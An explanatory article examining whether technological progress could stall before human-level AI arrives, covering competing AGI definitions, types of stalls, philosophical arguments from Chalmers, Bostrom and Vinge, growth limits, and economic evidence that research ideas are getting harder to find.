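# Could technological progress stall before human-level AI?

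## What counts as a stall, and what counts as human-level AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do essentially all the cognitive work humans can do. Most forecasts of when it will arrive assume that present trends in research, investment and computing power will continue. A technological stall occurs when progress slows so much that people fail to reach a goal by the time those trends implied. This could happen because ideas get harder to find, populations shrink, war or disease wrecks the industries that research depends on, chips or power or money run short, or governments order a halt.

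Whether any of these could prevent AGI depends partly on what counts as AGI, and even the people building it define it differently.

### A low bar and a high bar

Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, helped to popularise the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). In the podcast interview *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (Google DeepMind, 2025), he defined "minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can do at least the cognitive things people can typically do. "Full AGI" is a higher bar that covers everything human minds have managed, including developing new theories in physics and composing great symphonies. Legg distinguishes the two because a laboratory could build a machine that matches a typical person without knowing how to build one that matches Mozart.

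Legg would test for minimal AGI in two stages. First, the machine attempts perhaps thousands of tasks for which researchers know how people typically perform, and a single failure rules it out. If it passes, a team with full access to its internals gets a month or two to look for any cognitive task that people can typically do and the machine cannot. If the team finds none, Legg would call the machine AGI for most practical purposes. Strengths in other areas don't make up for a failure, so a model would not pass if it spoke 150 languages but miscounted the lines meeting at a point in a diagram, one of Legg's examples in 2025.

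Demis Hassabis, another co-founder of DeepMind, reserves the word AGI for the high bar and sets that bar higher still. In an interview, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026), he said AGI must have "all the cognitive capabilities humans can, and I mean all". The system would have to be able to come up with a new theory in physics, as Einstein did, and found a new genre in art. Solving a physics problem or producing a pastiche of existing art, which is easy, would not be enough. Hassabis also requires physical intelligence, such as the control athletes have over their bodies. One test he has proposed is to train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

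The definition of AGI can change a forecast by years. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, Legg expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. Different definitions also make it hard to compare forecasters. By October 2026, Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years, as Kanchwala reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). That is close to the date Legg had given for minimal AGI, a much easier target. Legg said on a podcast that people who seem to disagree with him about timelines often expect the same events but define AGI differently.

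Legg is associated with two definitions of AGI, one stricter than the other. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg co-wrote, uses AGI for a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Legg and Hassabis are also directors of the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays on AGI. Its launch essay requires all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, according to Constantin's *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (2026). Other definitions fall between these two. *A Definition of AGI* sets the standard at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and splits it into ten areas, such as memory and reasoning, so that a model can earn a partial score.

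Survey forecasts are even more sensitive to definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, compares two answers from the same 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The review attributes the gap to deployment, since automating labour takes adoption as well as capability. But deployment can hardly account for all 69 years, because a machine that beats people at every task could do every job, and employers would have strong reasons to use it. Some of the gap probably comes from wording, as the review also notes that different framings of the same milestone can shift estimates by ten to fifteen years. Both forecasts are old, and they are better evidence of how much definitions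 matter than of when AGI will arrive.

Definitions do not explain all the disagreement, though. Sarma and colleagues found that people in the same organisation, with the same data and the same definition, still reach very different conclusions.

### Kinds of stall

"Stall" can refer to things that hinder progress to very different degrees. The table uses a hypothetical case in which AGI is six years of work away at the present pace.

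| Term | What happens to progress | Example | When AGI arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown | It continues at a lower rate | US productivity growth since the early 1970s, apart from a revival around 2000 | In 12 years, if the pace halves now |
| Pause | It nearly stops and later resumes | The "AI winters" of the 1970s and late 1980s, when funders withdrew (a loose fit, since some research went on) | In 16 years, if the pause lasts ten |
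| Plateau | Technology stays near one level indefinitely | The cruising speed of airliners, little changed since the late 1950s | Never, if the plateau begins within the six years |
| Collapse | Society loses capacity it already had | Greece after about 1200 BC, where people lost the use of writing for some four centuries | After six years of work plus the time rebuilding takes, or never |

After ten years without progress, people cannot tell whether they are in a pause or a plateau. Anyone who says a technology has plateaued is therefore making a forecast, even if the chart is flat.

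If the capabilities of the best AI stopped improving, much would still change. Genewein and colleagues point out that better chips and more efficient methods keep cutting the cost of running any fixed task. If that cost fell fourfold a year, a job that takes $1 billion of compute today would cost about $250,000 in six years. Work that only a few laboratories can afford now would become an ordinary purchase.

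Stalls also differ in breadth. A general stall affects technology as a whole, and an AI-specific stall affects AI while other fields advance. A long fall in the number of researchers would tend to cause a general stall, while a ban on training large models would be specific to AI. Narrow stalls are fairly common. Airliners, for example, stopped getting faster during the same decades in which computers improved greatly. Figures for the whole economy can therefore reveal a general stall but may still be a poor guide to AI, which could stall while other fields advance or keep advancing for some time after they slow. It could not do so forever, because AI needs power stations and chip factories, which need a working industrial economy.

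### Impossible, out of reach, or stopped short

People who doubt that AGI will arrive may mean that it is impossible, that it is possible but current methods will not produce it, or that it is reachable but progress will stop first. People often confuse these claims, but different evidence bears on each.

The physicist Roger Penrose has long argued that human understanding involves something no computation can reproduce. If he is right, no amount of money or political goodwill will produce human-level AI through computation, and a stall would not change that. Legg argues the opposite, starting from hardware. The brain weighs a few pounds, runs on about 20 watts and sends signals at about 30 metres per second. A data centre can weigh millions of pounds, draw 200 megawatts and send signals at the speed of light. The data centre is ahead by a factor of a million or more on each measure, and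 Legg sees no reason why human intelligence should be the ceiling. The comparison is persuasive to anyone who already accepts that thinking is a kind of computation, but it does not answer Penrose, who rejects that premise.

Doubts about current methods are more common inside the field. They are usually about large language models, which are trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that the computer scientist Yann LeCun regards such models as "some kind of dead end". Hassabis disagrees and is sure that large models will be a key component of AGI, but in January 2026 he thought one or two more big breakthroughs would probably be necessary. His candidates were continual learning (the ability to keep learning after training ends), better memory and better long-term planning.

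Even if human-level AI requires a breakthrough, progress need not stall, because researchers may find it. A stall would occur if current methods reached their limits, investors lost patience, and the money and researchers left before anyone had a replacement. Genewein and colleagues think progress under the present approach may well reach its natural limits by the end of the decade. However, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rob Wiblin recalls that in October 2025 much of the industry was saying that AI agents would stay unreliable until someone solved continual learning or some similar problem. Two months later programmers were handing agents whole projects, and as far as Wiblin could tell nobody had made progress on any of the supposed blockers. AGI may still require solving those problems, but this suggests that people are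 bad at predicting the limits of a method.

Progress could also stop even if laboratories are using methods that would eventually lead to AGI, for example because a war cuts off the supply of chips or a treaty forbids the next training run. This is a stall in the strict sense. Engineers have likewise had workable outlines of a crewed trip to Mars for decades, but nobody has gone. Someone can be certain that AGI is achievable and still think it quite likely that humanity will not achieve it.

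### How people measure progress

Arguments about stalls lean on one measure from economics and three from AI.

Total factor productivity is the part of economic output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. Economists usually work it out as a remainder:

growth in total factor productivity = growth in output − (capital's share of income × growth in capital) − (labour's share of income × growth in labour)

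Suppose output grows by 3% in a year, capital by 3% and hours worked by 1%, and capital earns a third of national income. Capital then accounts for 1 percentage point of the growth and labour for about 0.7. The remaining 1.3 points are growth in total factor productivity. Economists treat it as a proxy for technology, because better methods let people produce more with the same machines and hours. Because it is calculated as a remainder, it also includes measurement errors and anything else the formula leaves out, and it excludes inventions that nobody has put to use yet.

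Compute is the amount of calculation used to train, test or run an AI model. Engineers count it in arithmetic operations, such as multiplications. People also use the word loosely for the chips and data centres that do the calculating.

Algorithmic progress means getting the same performance from less compute through better methods. For example, the compute needed to match AlexNet, a state-of-the-art image-recognition system in 2012, has since fallen by about two-thirds a year, according to estimates cited by Genewein and colleagues. Most of the gain came from many small changes, with few breakthroughs on the scale of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Cheaper chips, bigger budgets and better algorithms multiply together to increase what researchers call effective compute. If investors froze their budgets, chips and algorithms would still improve, at least for a while,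 so the immediate result would be a slowdown rather than a plateau.

An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a stated reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human rather than the AI. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tracks it mainly at 50% reliability. By that measure, a model with a four-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a professional four hours.

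Wiblin gives several reasons to read the figure with care. METR's tasks are clearly specified work in software, security and machine learning, which is probably what AI does best, and even at an AI company such work is only part of the job. The humans who set the benchmark times were new to the code, and an employee who knows it well might in some cases need only a tenth as long. The 50% success rate is also uneven across tasks. By METR's rule of thumb, models always succeed at about a third of the tasks at their horizon, sometimes succeed at another third, and never succeed at the rest. Repeated attempts help only with the middle group, and an employer who wanted to do without people would also need the tasks that models never complete.

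### The distance that remains

As of December 2026, AI systems can do work that few specialists could, but they still fail at things most adults find easy. Genewein and colleagues list several of the year's results. AI proved that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, can break down in finite time. It also proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum computers, translated a program of about 500,000 lines into another programming language in under two weeks, and found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system and drafted patches for them. In July, Wiblin reported that the best models had reached the top of METR's scale, often completing tasks that take people 12 to 24 hours, but still struggled with messy work such as running a shop. The directors of the DeepMind Institute wrote in September that current systems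 fail at some basic tasks and that they expected those gaps to close soon. Constantin reported that Legg thought it premature to declare that AGI had arrived. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against the previous 18 months and found that nearly everyone except the heads of AI companies had expected slower progress.

How much progress is still needed depends on the definition of human-level AI. For minimal AGI, what remains is a shrinking list of gaps in ability. Hassabis's AGI must also be inventive enough to come up with questions as well as answer them. The results above do not settle whether AI can do that, since the two proofs answer questions that people had already posed.

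A stall can prevent AGI only if it comes before researchers have covered that distance. Slow causes therefore matter much less than sudden ones if AGI is near. A population that shrinks over the next sixty years is almost irrelevant if AGI is three years away, but could be decisive if it is eighty years away. A war that destroyed the leading chip factories next year would matter in both cases. A stall could also come between the two bars, after machines match a typical person but before they match Einstein. It would then have to persist even though laboratories could copy those machines by the million and set them to work on the stalled research.

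## The argument that continued progress leads to AGI unless something stops it

Many people expect AGI without having a date in mind. They reason roughly as follows:

1. A machine can have human-level intelligence.
2. With enough further research, people would work out how to build one.
3. Research will not effectively cease before they do.

If all these premises are true, AGI arrives eventually. The argument doesn't depend on fast progress or on any particular method, so it would still hold if large language models failed. Someone who expects a permanent stall only needs to deny the third premise.

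### What Chalmers meant by "absent defeaters"

The best-known philosophical version of the argument is in David Chalmers's *The Singularity* (2010). His opening premise is that there will be AI "before long, absent defeaters". By AI he means a system at least as intelligent as the average human, which is close to Legg's minimal AGI, and by "before long" he means within centuries.

Chalmers offers two main reasons to believe this. One is that the brain is a machine whose parts interact according to laws. People will eventually be able to simulate those parts closely enough to reproduce human behavior, and a system that behaves like that counts as AI. Chalmers thinks this argument holds even if, as Penrose believes, the brain relies on non-computable quantum processes. Those processes are physical, so engineers could in principle build a device that uses them too. It wouldn't be a computer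 in the usual sense, but the argument doesn't require one. The remaining objection is that something non-physical helps to run the brain and that nobody could copy it. Chalmers sees little evidence for this but does not regard the matter as settled.

His other reason is that evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight, so people, who have some, should be able to do it much faster. This is good evidence that human-level intelligence is possible, but weaker evidence that people can build it. Evolution had billions of years and a planet full of organisms. Its success may also have required a lot of luck. We can't tell from the fact that we exist, because any species able to ask the question must live on a planet where evolution produced intelligence.

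In 2010, Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over half, and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. Hassabis, who uses a stricter definition, now expects it well before 2040.

The clause "absent defeaters" drew suspicion early on. A 2009 post on the blog Rationally Speaking, about one of Chalmers's talks, took it to mean absent anything that may get in the way. On that reading the premise is nearly empty, because anything that kept AI from arriving would count as a defeater. Chalmers's published paper uses the term more narrowly, for something that prevents intelligent systems from using a capacity they have to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war that destroyed the laboratories of people who could have built AGI would be a defeater. But if AGI is beyond human ability, there is no such capacity to block, and the premise is false.

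Chalmers divides defeaters into situational ones, such as disasters and shortages of energy or money, and motivational ones, where people don't want to build AI or somebody prevents them. He thought motivational defeaters were the most likely, but that it was far from obvious there would be any. He admits that the line between an unfavourable situation and a missing capacity is blurry, and gives resource limits as an example. Ideas getting harder to find is another unclear case. Nobody is stopping the researchers and they still want to succeed, but each step takes more resources than the last, and at some point it becomes odd to say that they could take the next one.

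The AI-risk researchers Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon included this case in a list of "speed bumps" in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012). Their list has four entries:

- an end to Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip
- the depletion of low-hanging fruit, so that each discovery takes more effort than the one before
- societal collapse
- disinclination, including active prevention

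The term "speed bump" is optimistic because it suggests that progress would only slow or pause. Any of the four could have that effect, but a permanent ban or a collapse without recovery would end progress toward AGI.

### Bostrom's conjecture and the four futures

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a broader claim that covers AGI as one case. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) proposes a "technological completion conjecture", which says that unless scientific and technological efforts effectively cease, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. They may neglect a technology for a long time, but general progress keeps making it easier to develop, until even a tiny effort is enough. Neural networks are a partial example. Relatively few researchers worked on them in the 1990s, and they took off after chips designed for video games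 made them cheap to train.

Bostrom points out that the conjecture could be false in two ways. A technology could be physically possible but too difficult for people ever to develop. Or people could be able to develop it but never do so, even though they continue other research. For example, they might permanently ban AGI while still curing diseases and building better aircraft.

The conjecture also doesn't apply if research ceases. To work out whether it will, Bostrom sorts humanity's possible futures into four families: extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. Posthumanity is his term for a level of technological or economic development that radically changes the human condition. AGI would probably lead there, but people could also get there by other routes, such as biotechnology.

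Bostrom takes the possibility of extinction seriously. He earlier wrote that it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster, which includes extinction, below 25%. He also notes that published estimates may be too high, because scholars who think the danger is high are more likely to write books about it.

In recurrent collapse, civilisation repeatedly falls and recovers. Bostrom doubts that this could last, because the causes of collapse would have to be strong enough to bring down every advanced civilisation but never strong enough to kill everyone. If each cycle has a 10% chance of ending the pattern, through extinction or a breakthrough, the pattern has about a 0.5% chance of lasting 50 cycles. It could last for ever only if the chance of it ending shrank quickly enough with each cycle.

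A plateau is the future that matters most for the argument, since civilisation survives but may never reach AGI. Bostrom considers three possible causes. Anything more advanced might be physically impossible, but he finds no sign that it is. People might decide to stop, but they would have to stop everywhere and for good, and a regime with enough surveillance to enforce that might already have changed the human condition. Or the next advances might be too hard. If a task divides into steps that people can manage one at a time, having many steps only makes it slow. Difficulty becomes a real barrier if people must build something enormously complex that tolerates no errors, and cannot test the parts separately or learn by trial and error.

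Modern AI does not look like that kind of task. Developers train a model by making many small corrections, and a model that makes mistakes can still be useful and can be improved. Bostrom also argues that complexity would have to block biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI together to keep humanity on a plateau, which seems unlikely. This argument is weaker when applied to AGI, because complexity would only have to block AI. It would still have to block several routes, since Chalmers lists brain emulation, artificial evolution, direct programming and machine learning, but these have more in common with one another than with gene editing.

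Bostrom's argument is also about the very long run. He asks whether people who doubt that a technology will be developed think it still won't exist in 10,000 years. Someone could answer that it probably will, and still expect progress to stall for three centuries.

### Research that never stops and never arrives

Even research that goes on for ever might not reach AGI. Suppose that the first decade of work raises AI's ability by 1 unit, the next by 1/2, the next by 1/4, and so on. Ability rises in every decade, but after *n* decades the total is

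1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2 − 1/2ⁿ⁻¹

which never reaches 2. If AGI requires 1.9 units, researchers get there in the fifth decade. If it requires 2.1, they never get there, and at no point does anyone see progress stop. The argument therefore needs more than research that does not cease. The gains also have to add up to enough.

Gains that shrink every decade can still add up without limit. If the gains are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total passes 2.1 in the fifth decade and eventually passes any number, though it takes more than 12,000 decades to pass 10. If the gains instead halve each decade, the total never reaches 2. After three decades the two totals are 1.83 and 1.75, and it would be hard to tell them apart with real measurements.

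Chalmers discusses the same pattern for machines that design their successors. He imagines that a 10% gain in intelligence allows a further gain of only 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. Even if those gains compound forever, the machines end up only about 21% more intelligent than when they started. He thinks such diminishing returns may be the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion, but he suspects that gains in intelligence would more likely lead to larger ones.

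Forecasters have had mixed results predicting where growth will level off. The physicist Theodore Modis has spent decades fitting S-curves, which rise steeply and then flatten, to all kinds of growth. In 2005 he fitted one to internet use and predicted that it would settle at around 72% (Fisher and Severini, 2025, *Making AI Inevitable*). In the United States it has since reached about 92%. The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that individual technologies follow S-curves but thinks a new one takes over as each levels off, so that overall growth stays exponential. The two can disagree about the same history because the early part of an S-curve looks very much like an exponential.

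A ceiling on AI's abilities would prevent AGI only if it fell between what AI can do now and what humans can do. As AI improves, that range narrows, and a ceiling inside it would be more of a coincidence. Chalmers adds that it would be surprising if evolution had recently brought humans close to the upper limit of possible intelligence.

A ceiling near the human level would be less of a coincidence if models had to learn from what people do in similar situations. The economist Daron Acemoglu, whom Fisher and Severini cite, argues that they must do this when nobody has good information about the right outcome, so they will do no better than people in those cases. This limit would do little to prevent minimal AGI, but it could rule out the inventiveness that Hassabis requires. AI has already proved mathematical conjectures that people had failed to prove, so the ceiling does not apply where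 a computer can check the answer. It may still apply to work such as management or design, where good results are hard to measure.

### Vinge's Age of Failed Dreams

Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, described a way that research could fail without a disaster to trigger the failure. He had done more than almost anyone to popularise the "Singularity", by which he meant the point when people create, or become, beings that surpass humans in every intellectual and creative respect. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, a February 2007 talk whose slides he published, he asked what the world would look like if that point never came.

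His answer begins with software. Hardware keeps getting more powerful, but programmers never learn to make full use of it, and their attempts fail more and more spectacularly. Some projects go so badly that no amount of money can hide it, and the owners have to abandon them. This had already happened at the FBI, the US tax service and air traffic control, according to the Long Now Foundation's summary, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?* (2007). Full automation makes the failures worse. Human controllers occasionally let aircraft collide, but a bug in a fully automatic system could send a dozen to the same point in the sky.

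Customers who can't exploit better chips then stop asking for them, and manufacturers slow down. Moore's law fails even though nobody has reached a physical limit. Materials science also stagnates, partly because it relied on each new generation of computers. Simple, regular hardware, such as data storage, stalls last. People are left with superb entertainment and enormous databases that they lack the software to use properly. Strong AI and the technologies that depend on it never arrive. Vinge called this the Age of Failed Dreams, and pictured elderly nerds in 2040 asking where the Singularity was.

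In Vinge's story, a stall in AI turns into a general one. So far, though, software has kept improving, as AI's translation of whole programs shows. The economic part of the story has held up better. Chipmakers improve their products because customers pay for them, and if buyers decided that AI was not worth the money, chip development could slow long before it reached a physical limit.

Vinge then sketched three scenarios spanning tens of thousands of years. In "A Return to MADness", environmental stress pushes nations back into mutually assured destruction, the Cold War arrangement in which each side can destroy the other. Tens of thousands of warheads go off in one "bad afternoon", and the survivors gradually die out. Vinge thought people were so worried about nuclear terrorism that they were forgetting this might have happened within days at any time from 1970 to 1990, perhaps without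 any conscious political decision.

The Golden Age is much happier. Population declines peacefully and settles at around three billion, education spreads, and everyone has a high standard of living. Medicine keeps very old people youthful, which gives them a personal stake in the next few centuries. Even in this scenario, Vinge thought it reasonable to expect humanity to become something greater after 20,000 or 50,000 years, with or without a Singularity.

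In Vinge's Wheel of Time scenario, disasters repeatedly bring civilisation down, and each time it recovers with the help of archaeologists and "software dumpster divers" who dig up lost tools. Vinge found this much more plausible than the Golden Age and, according to the Foundation's summary, the most probable of the three scenarios. He admitted that almost nothing is known about how deep or long such cycles would be. He wanted self-sufficient settlements in space because humanity has only one civilisation to learn from and could lose it.

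None of this was his main forecast. In his slides, he called the Singularity "the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for our near future", which left open the possibility that a catastrophe was even more likely. The Foundation's summary leaves out "non-catastrophic" and describes him as calling the Singularity the most likely outcome.

### Growth cannot stay steady for ever

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues in *This Can't Go On* that the world economy cannot keep growing by a few percent a year over the long run. People who find both AGI and collapse far-fetched often assume that it will. At 2% a year, roughly the recent rate in the most developed economies, the economy would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size after 8,200 years. The galaxy probably contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and people could not leave it in that time without travelling faster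 than light, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's.

One objection is that wealth need not be made of matter, since people pay for songs and ideas and might come to value them more and more. In *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, Karnofsky answers with extremely generous assumptions. He imagines one person for every atom in the galaxy, each living a year in which every second is worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year. At 2% annual growth, the economy would reach even that size in about 9,150 years. He concedes that this does not prove continued growth impossible, but it would require a completely transformed galaxy, and the only reason to expect it is a trend a couple of centuries old.

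Karnofsky concludes that one of three things has to happen: growth fades into stagnation, a catastrophe causes a collapse, or growth explodes and reaches its limits much sooner. If the economy doubled every year, it would hit those limits within about 250 years. He does not think stagnation is the most likely outcome, because growth has sped up over thousands of years and advanced AI could speed it up again.

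Karnofsky reports in *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?* that some readers dismissed these limits as thousands of years away. They have a point where AGI is concerned. Growth of 2% a year could continue for another 500 years, making the economy about 20,000 times larger, without coming near the limits he describes. That is ample time to develop AGI if it is possible. His argument does show that steady growth is temporary, so a stall would not be abnormal, but it doesn't show whether a stall or AGI would come first.

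### The charge that forecasters treat AGI as inevitable

Mark Fisher and John Severini, of Georgetown University's government department, think that many forecasts of AI mistake one possible path of history for a law. They trace this habit at least to the historian Henry Adams, who noticed in 1904 that coal output kept doubling, extended the pattern to human thought, and later predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Fisher and Severini find the same reasoning in Vinge's early essays and in Kurzweil, who calls the Singularity humanity's destiny. They think more careful writers reason this way too. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* relied on surveys of experts, but about 68% of the respondents in the main survey came from conferences run by the people who conducted it. Such a survey may only reflect the assumptions of people who already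 take AGI seriously.

Some writers still claim that AGI is inevitable. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) state that AI agents able to replace human workers entirely "will inevitably be created" because they will be so much more useful than tools that only assist people. Their company, Mechanize, aims to automate the whole economy, so they have an interest in this conclusion. In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago rejects their view as total technological determinism and argues that people can choose which technologies to develop first.

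Fisher and Severini say that anyone who believes AGI is on the horizon must show that non-biological intelligence is feasible and recognisable, that the historical process stays much the same over the long run, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. Someone who calls AGI inevitable must also be certain of all this, a certainty they compare to faith. This is a fair criticism of Kurzweil, but the argument at the start of this section requires weaker assumptions. Progress does not have to be exponential to reach a fixed target, since equal gains each decade would also reach it. Bostrom, whom Fisher and Severini count among the moderates, claims only that AGI is likely if research continues.

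AGI also depends less on particular people and events than it first appears, because many paths can lead to the same invention. In *Progression of the Inevitable*, Kevin Kelly points out that Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both applied to patent the telephone on 14 February 1876, and that Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection. If Bell had fallen ill that year, the world would still have had telephones. Allan Dafoe, who leads work on AI safety and governance at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours that military and economic competition then forces people to use what they invent, because groups that refuse a useful technology come under pressure from groups that adopt it. When Chalmers asked cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point whether their government might block advanced AI, the consensus was that it would not, for fear that a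 foreign power would develop it first.

This reply works best for a society that already has what the invention requires. Bell and Gray lived in the same country at the same time, with the same telegraph industry. Their race shows that one inventor could replace another, but not that every society would have reached the point where the telephone was the next step. Bostrom himself allows that if history ran again, the Industrial Revolution might come at a different time or not at all. Research also needs people and money every year, so, as the forum essay *Steelman arguments against the idea that AGI is inevitable and will arrive soon* puts it, "By default, there is no progress."

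Competition to build AGI could also weaken. Fisher and Severini argue that if AGI becomes inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed that it was. Governments and companies race because they expect to benefit. If several years of disappointing results persuaded them that they wouldn't, the race could end without any treaty or disaster, and funding for the next attempt would end too.

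## Whether ideas are getting harder to find

Progress could also stall even though funders are willing to pay for it, if each advance costs so much more than the last that budgets can't keep up. This is the main scientific reason to expect a stall, and economists discuss it as the question of whether ideas are getting harder to find.

Ideas could plausibly be getting harder to find. Researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first. Newcomers also have to learn what their predecessors found before they can add to it, and this learning takes longer as knowledge accumulates. The economist Benjamin Jones called this the burden of knowledge. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) lists another barrier: as disciplines split into narrower specialties, people find it harder to combine ideas from several of them.

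### Jones's equation

Another economist, Charles Jones of Stanford University, expresses the problem as an equation. In the version that Jones uses in *The End of Economic Growth?*, it is

growth rate of A = α × N^λ / A^β

- A is the stock of ideas, or the level of technology. Nobody can count ideas directly, so economists usually use productivity as a stand-in.
- N is research effort, such as the number of researchers. Jones counts the whole population here, since anyone might have an idea.
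- α (alpha) is a constant that sets the scale.
- λ (lambda) is how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice the growth rate. If it is 3/4, they produce only 68% more, perhaps because some of them duplicate each other's work.
- β (beta) is how quickly ideas get harder to find as A rises. If β is 0, they don't get harder at all, and a constant number of researchers produces constant growth for ever. The economist Paul Romer assumed this in an influential model of 1990.

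If β is above 0, steady growth requires growing effort. The growth rate of A stays constant only if N^λ rises as fast as A^β. N^λ grows at λ times the growth rate of N, and A^β grows at β times the growth rate of A, so

λ × growth rate of N = β × growth rate of A

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of N

Estimates for the US economy put β at about 3 if λ is 1, or about 2 if λ is 3/4. Either way λ/β is roughly a third, so research effort has to grow by about 3% a year to keep technology improving by 1% a year.

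If effort stays constant instead, growth slows but never reaches zero. Solving the equation for a fixed N gives

A after t years = A today × (1 + β × g × t)^(1/β)

where g is today's growth rate. The expression in brackets keeps rising, so A has no ceiling. But with β at 3 and g at 1%, technology takes 233 years to become twice as good, and another 1,867 years to double again. If growth had stayed at 1%, each doubling would have taken about 70 years. This is a slowdown rather than a plateau, though people living in the second of those periods might not notice the difference. A level that A never passes appears only if effort shrinks, for instance because the population does.

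### What Bloom and colleagues measured

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) tested whether β is above zero. The paper divided the growth rate of a technology by the number of researchers working on it, and called the result research productivity. If Romer's assumption were right, research productivity would stay constant over time.

They usually estimated the number of researchers by dividing spending on research and development (R&D) by the wage of highly educated workers. By this measure, a company's research effort does not grow if its budget doubles only because salaries have doubled. The estimate also includes spending on laboratories and equipment, converted into the number of researchers the same money would have hired.

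The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from the early 1970s, but by 2014 each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as at the start. If chipmakers had needed 1,000 researchers in 1971, a doubling would have taken 2,000 researcher-years then and more than 36,000 by 2014. Over those 43 years, the industry had to increase its research effort by almost 7% a year, doubling it every decade or so, to keep the same pace.

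The rise in research effort is weaker evidence that the field was running out of ideas than it seems, because chip density also rose about three-million-fold, doubling every two years for 43 years. With λ at 1, the value of β that fits this increase and the 18-fold rise in effort is only about 0.2. If chipmakers had stopped adding researchers at some point, the formula implies that density would still have risen about 14-fold over the next ten years, compared with 32-fold under Moore's law, assuming they did not run into a physical limit.

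Progress in medicine and farming was much slower. The number of new types of drug approved each year in the US showed little trend for decades, while research effort rose ninefold between 1970 and 2014. Research productivity had fallen by a factor of 11 by 2007, then recovered to a fifth of its 1970 level by 2014. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that counting approvals ignores how important each drug is. For crops, they measured yield per acre, which roughly doubled for US corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat between 1960 and 2015, while research generally grew by a much larger factor.

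The estimates in the table come from the *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2019). They assume that researchers' pay rose 1% a year faster than in the main calculation, which lowers the estimated growth in research effort and makes the decline in research productivity less steep. The last column is calculated from β, with λ set to 1.

| What improved | Period | Change in research productivity per year | β | Effort needed to keep the same growth rate once the technology is twice as good |
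|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930–2015 | −4.1% | 2.5 | 5.7 times |
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | −5.8% | 0.2 | 1.15 times |
| US agriculture | 1970–2007 | −2.7% | 1.6 | 3 times |
| Corn yields, counting only research on better seeds | 1969–2009 | −8.9% | 6.4 | 84 times |
| Cotton yields, also counting research on crop protection | 1969–2009 | +2.3% | −1.7 | 0.3 times |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | −2.5% | Not estimated | Not estimated |

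Bloom and colleagues write that ideas are getting harder to find "everywhere we look", but cotton is an exception on the broader measure of research. The title of a review by the economist Matt Clancy, *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, is more accurate.

The differences between fields matter more for AI than the average does. Research productivity fell faster for chips than for agriculture, yet β is far lower for chips because each year's research produced so much more improvement. Applying the economy-wide figure to AI assumes that AI is more like farming than like chips.

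### Is the decline real?

Bloom and colleagues treat equal percentage gains as equal amounts of progress. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short commentary on their paper, questions that benchmark. *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* makes the same objection by comparing research to fuel and the economy to a moving vehicle. Someone who expected a steady supply of fuel to increase a vehicle's speed by the same percentage every minute would conclude that speed was "getting harder to find", but only because the expectation was wrong.

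Measuring progress in absolute amounts instead of percentages reverses the result for chips. A researcher in 2014 added a much smaller percentage to chip density than one in 1971, but about 165,000 times as many transistors per unit of area. But across the whole economy, ideas have become harder to find by either measure. When β is exactly 1, constant effort adds the same absolute amount to A every year, and when β is above 1, it adds less and less. Economy-wide estimates of β are well above 1. The choice of measure can't change how much work remains before AGI.

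Research effort is also hard to measure. According to the essay with the vehicle comparison, Bloom and colleagues found that the US had 23 times as many researchers as in 1930. But a larger workforce may be less talented on average. Suppose ten people of equal ability do all the research, and ten more join who are half as good. The number of researchers doubles but total output rises by only 50%, so output per researcher falls by a quarter even though ideas are no harder to find.

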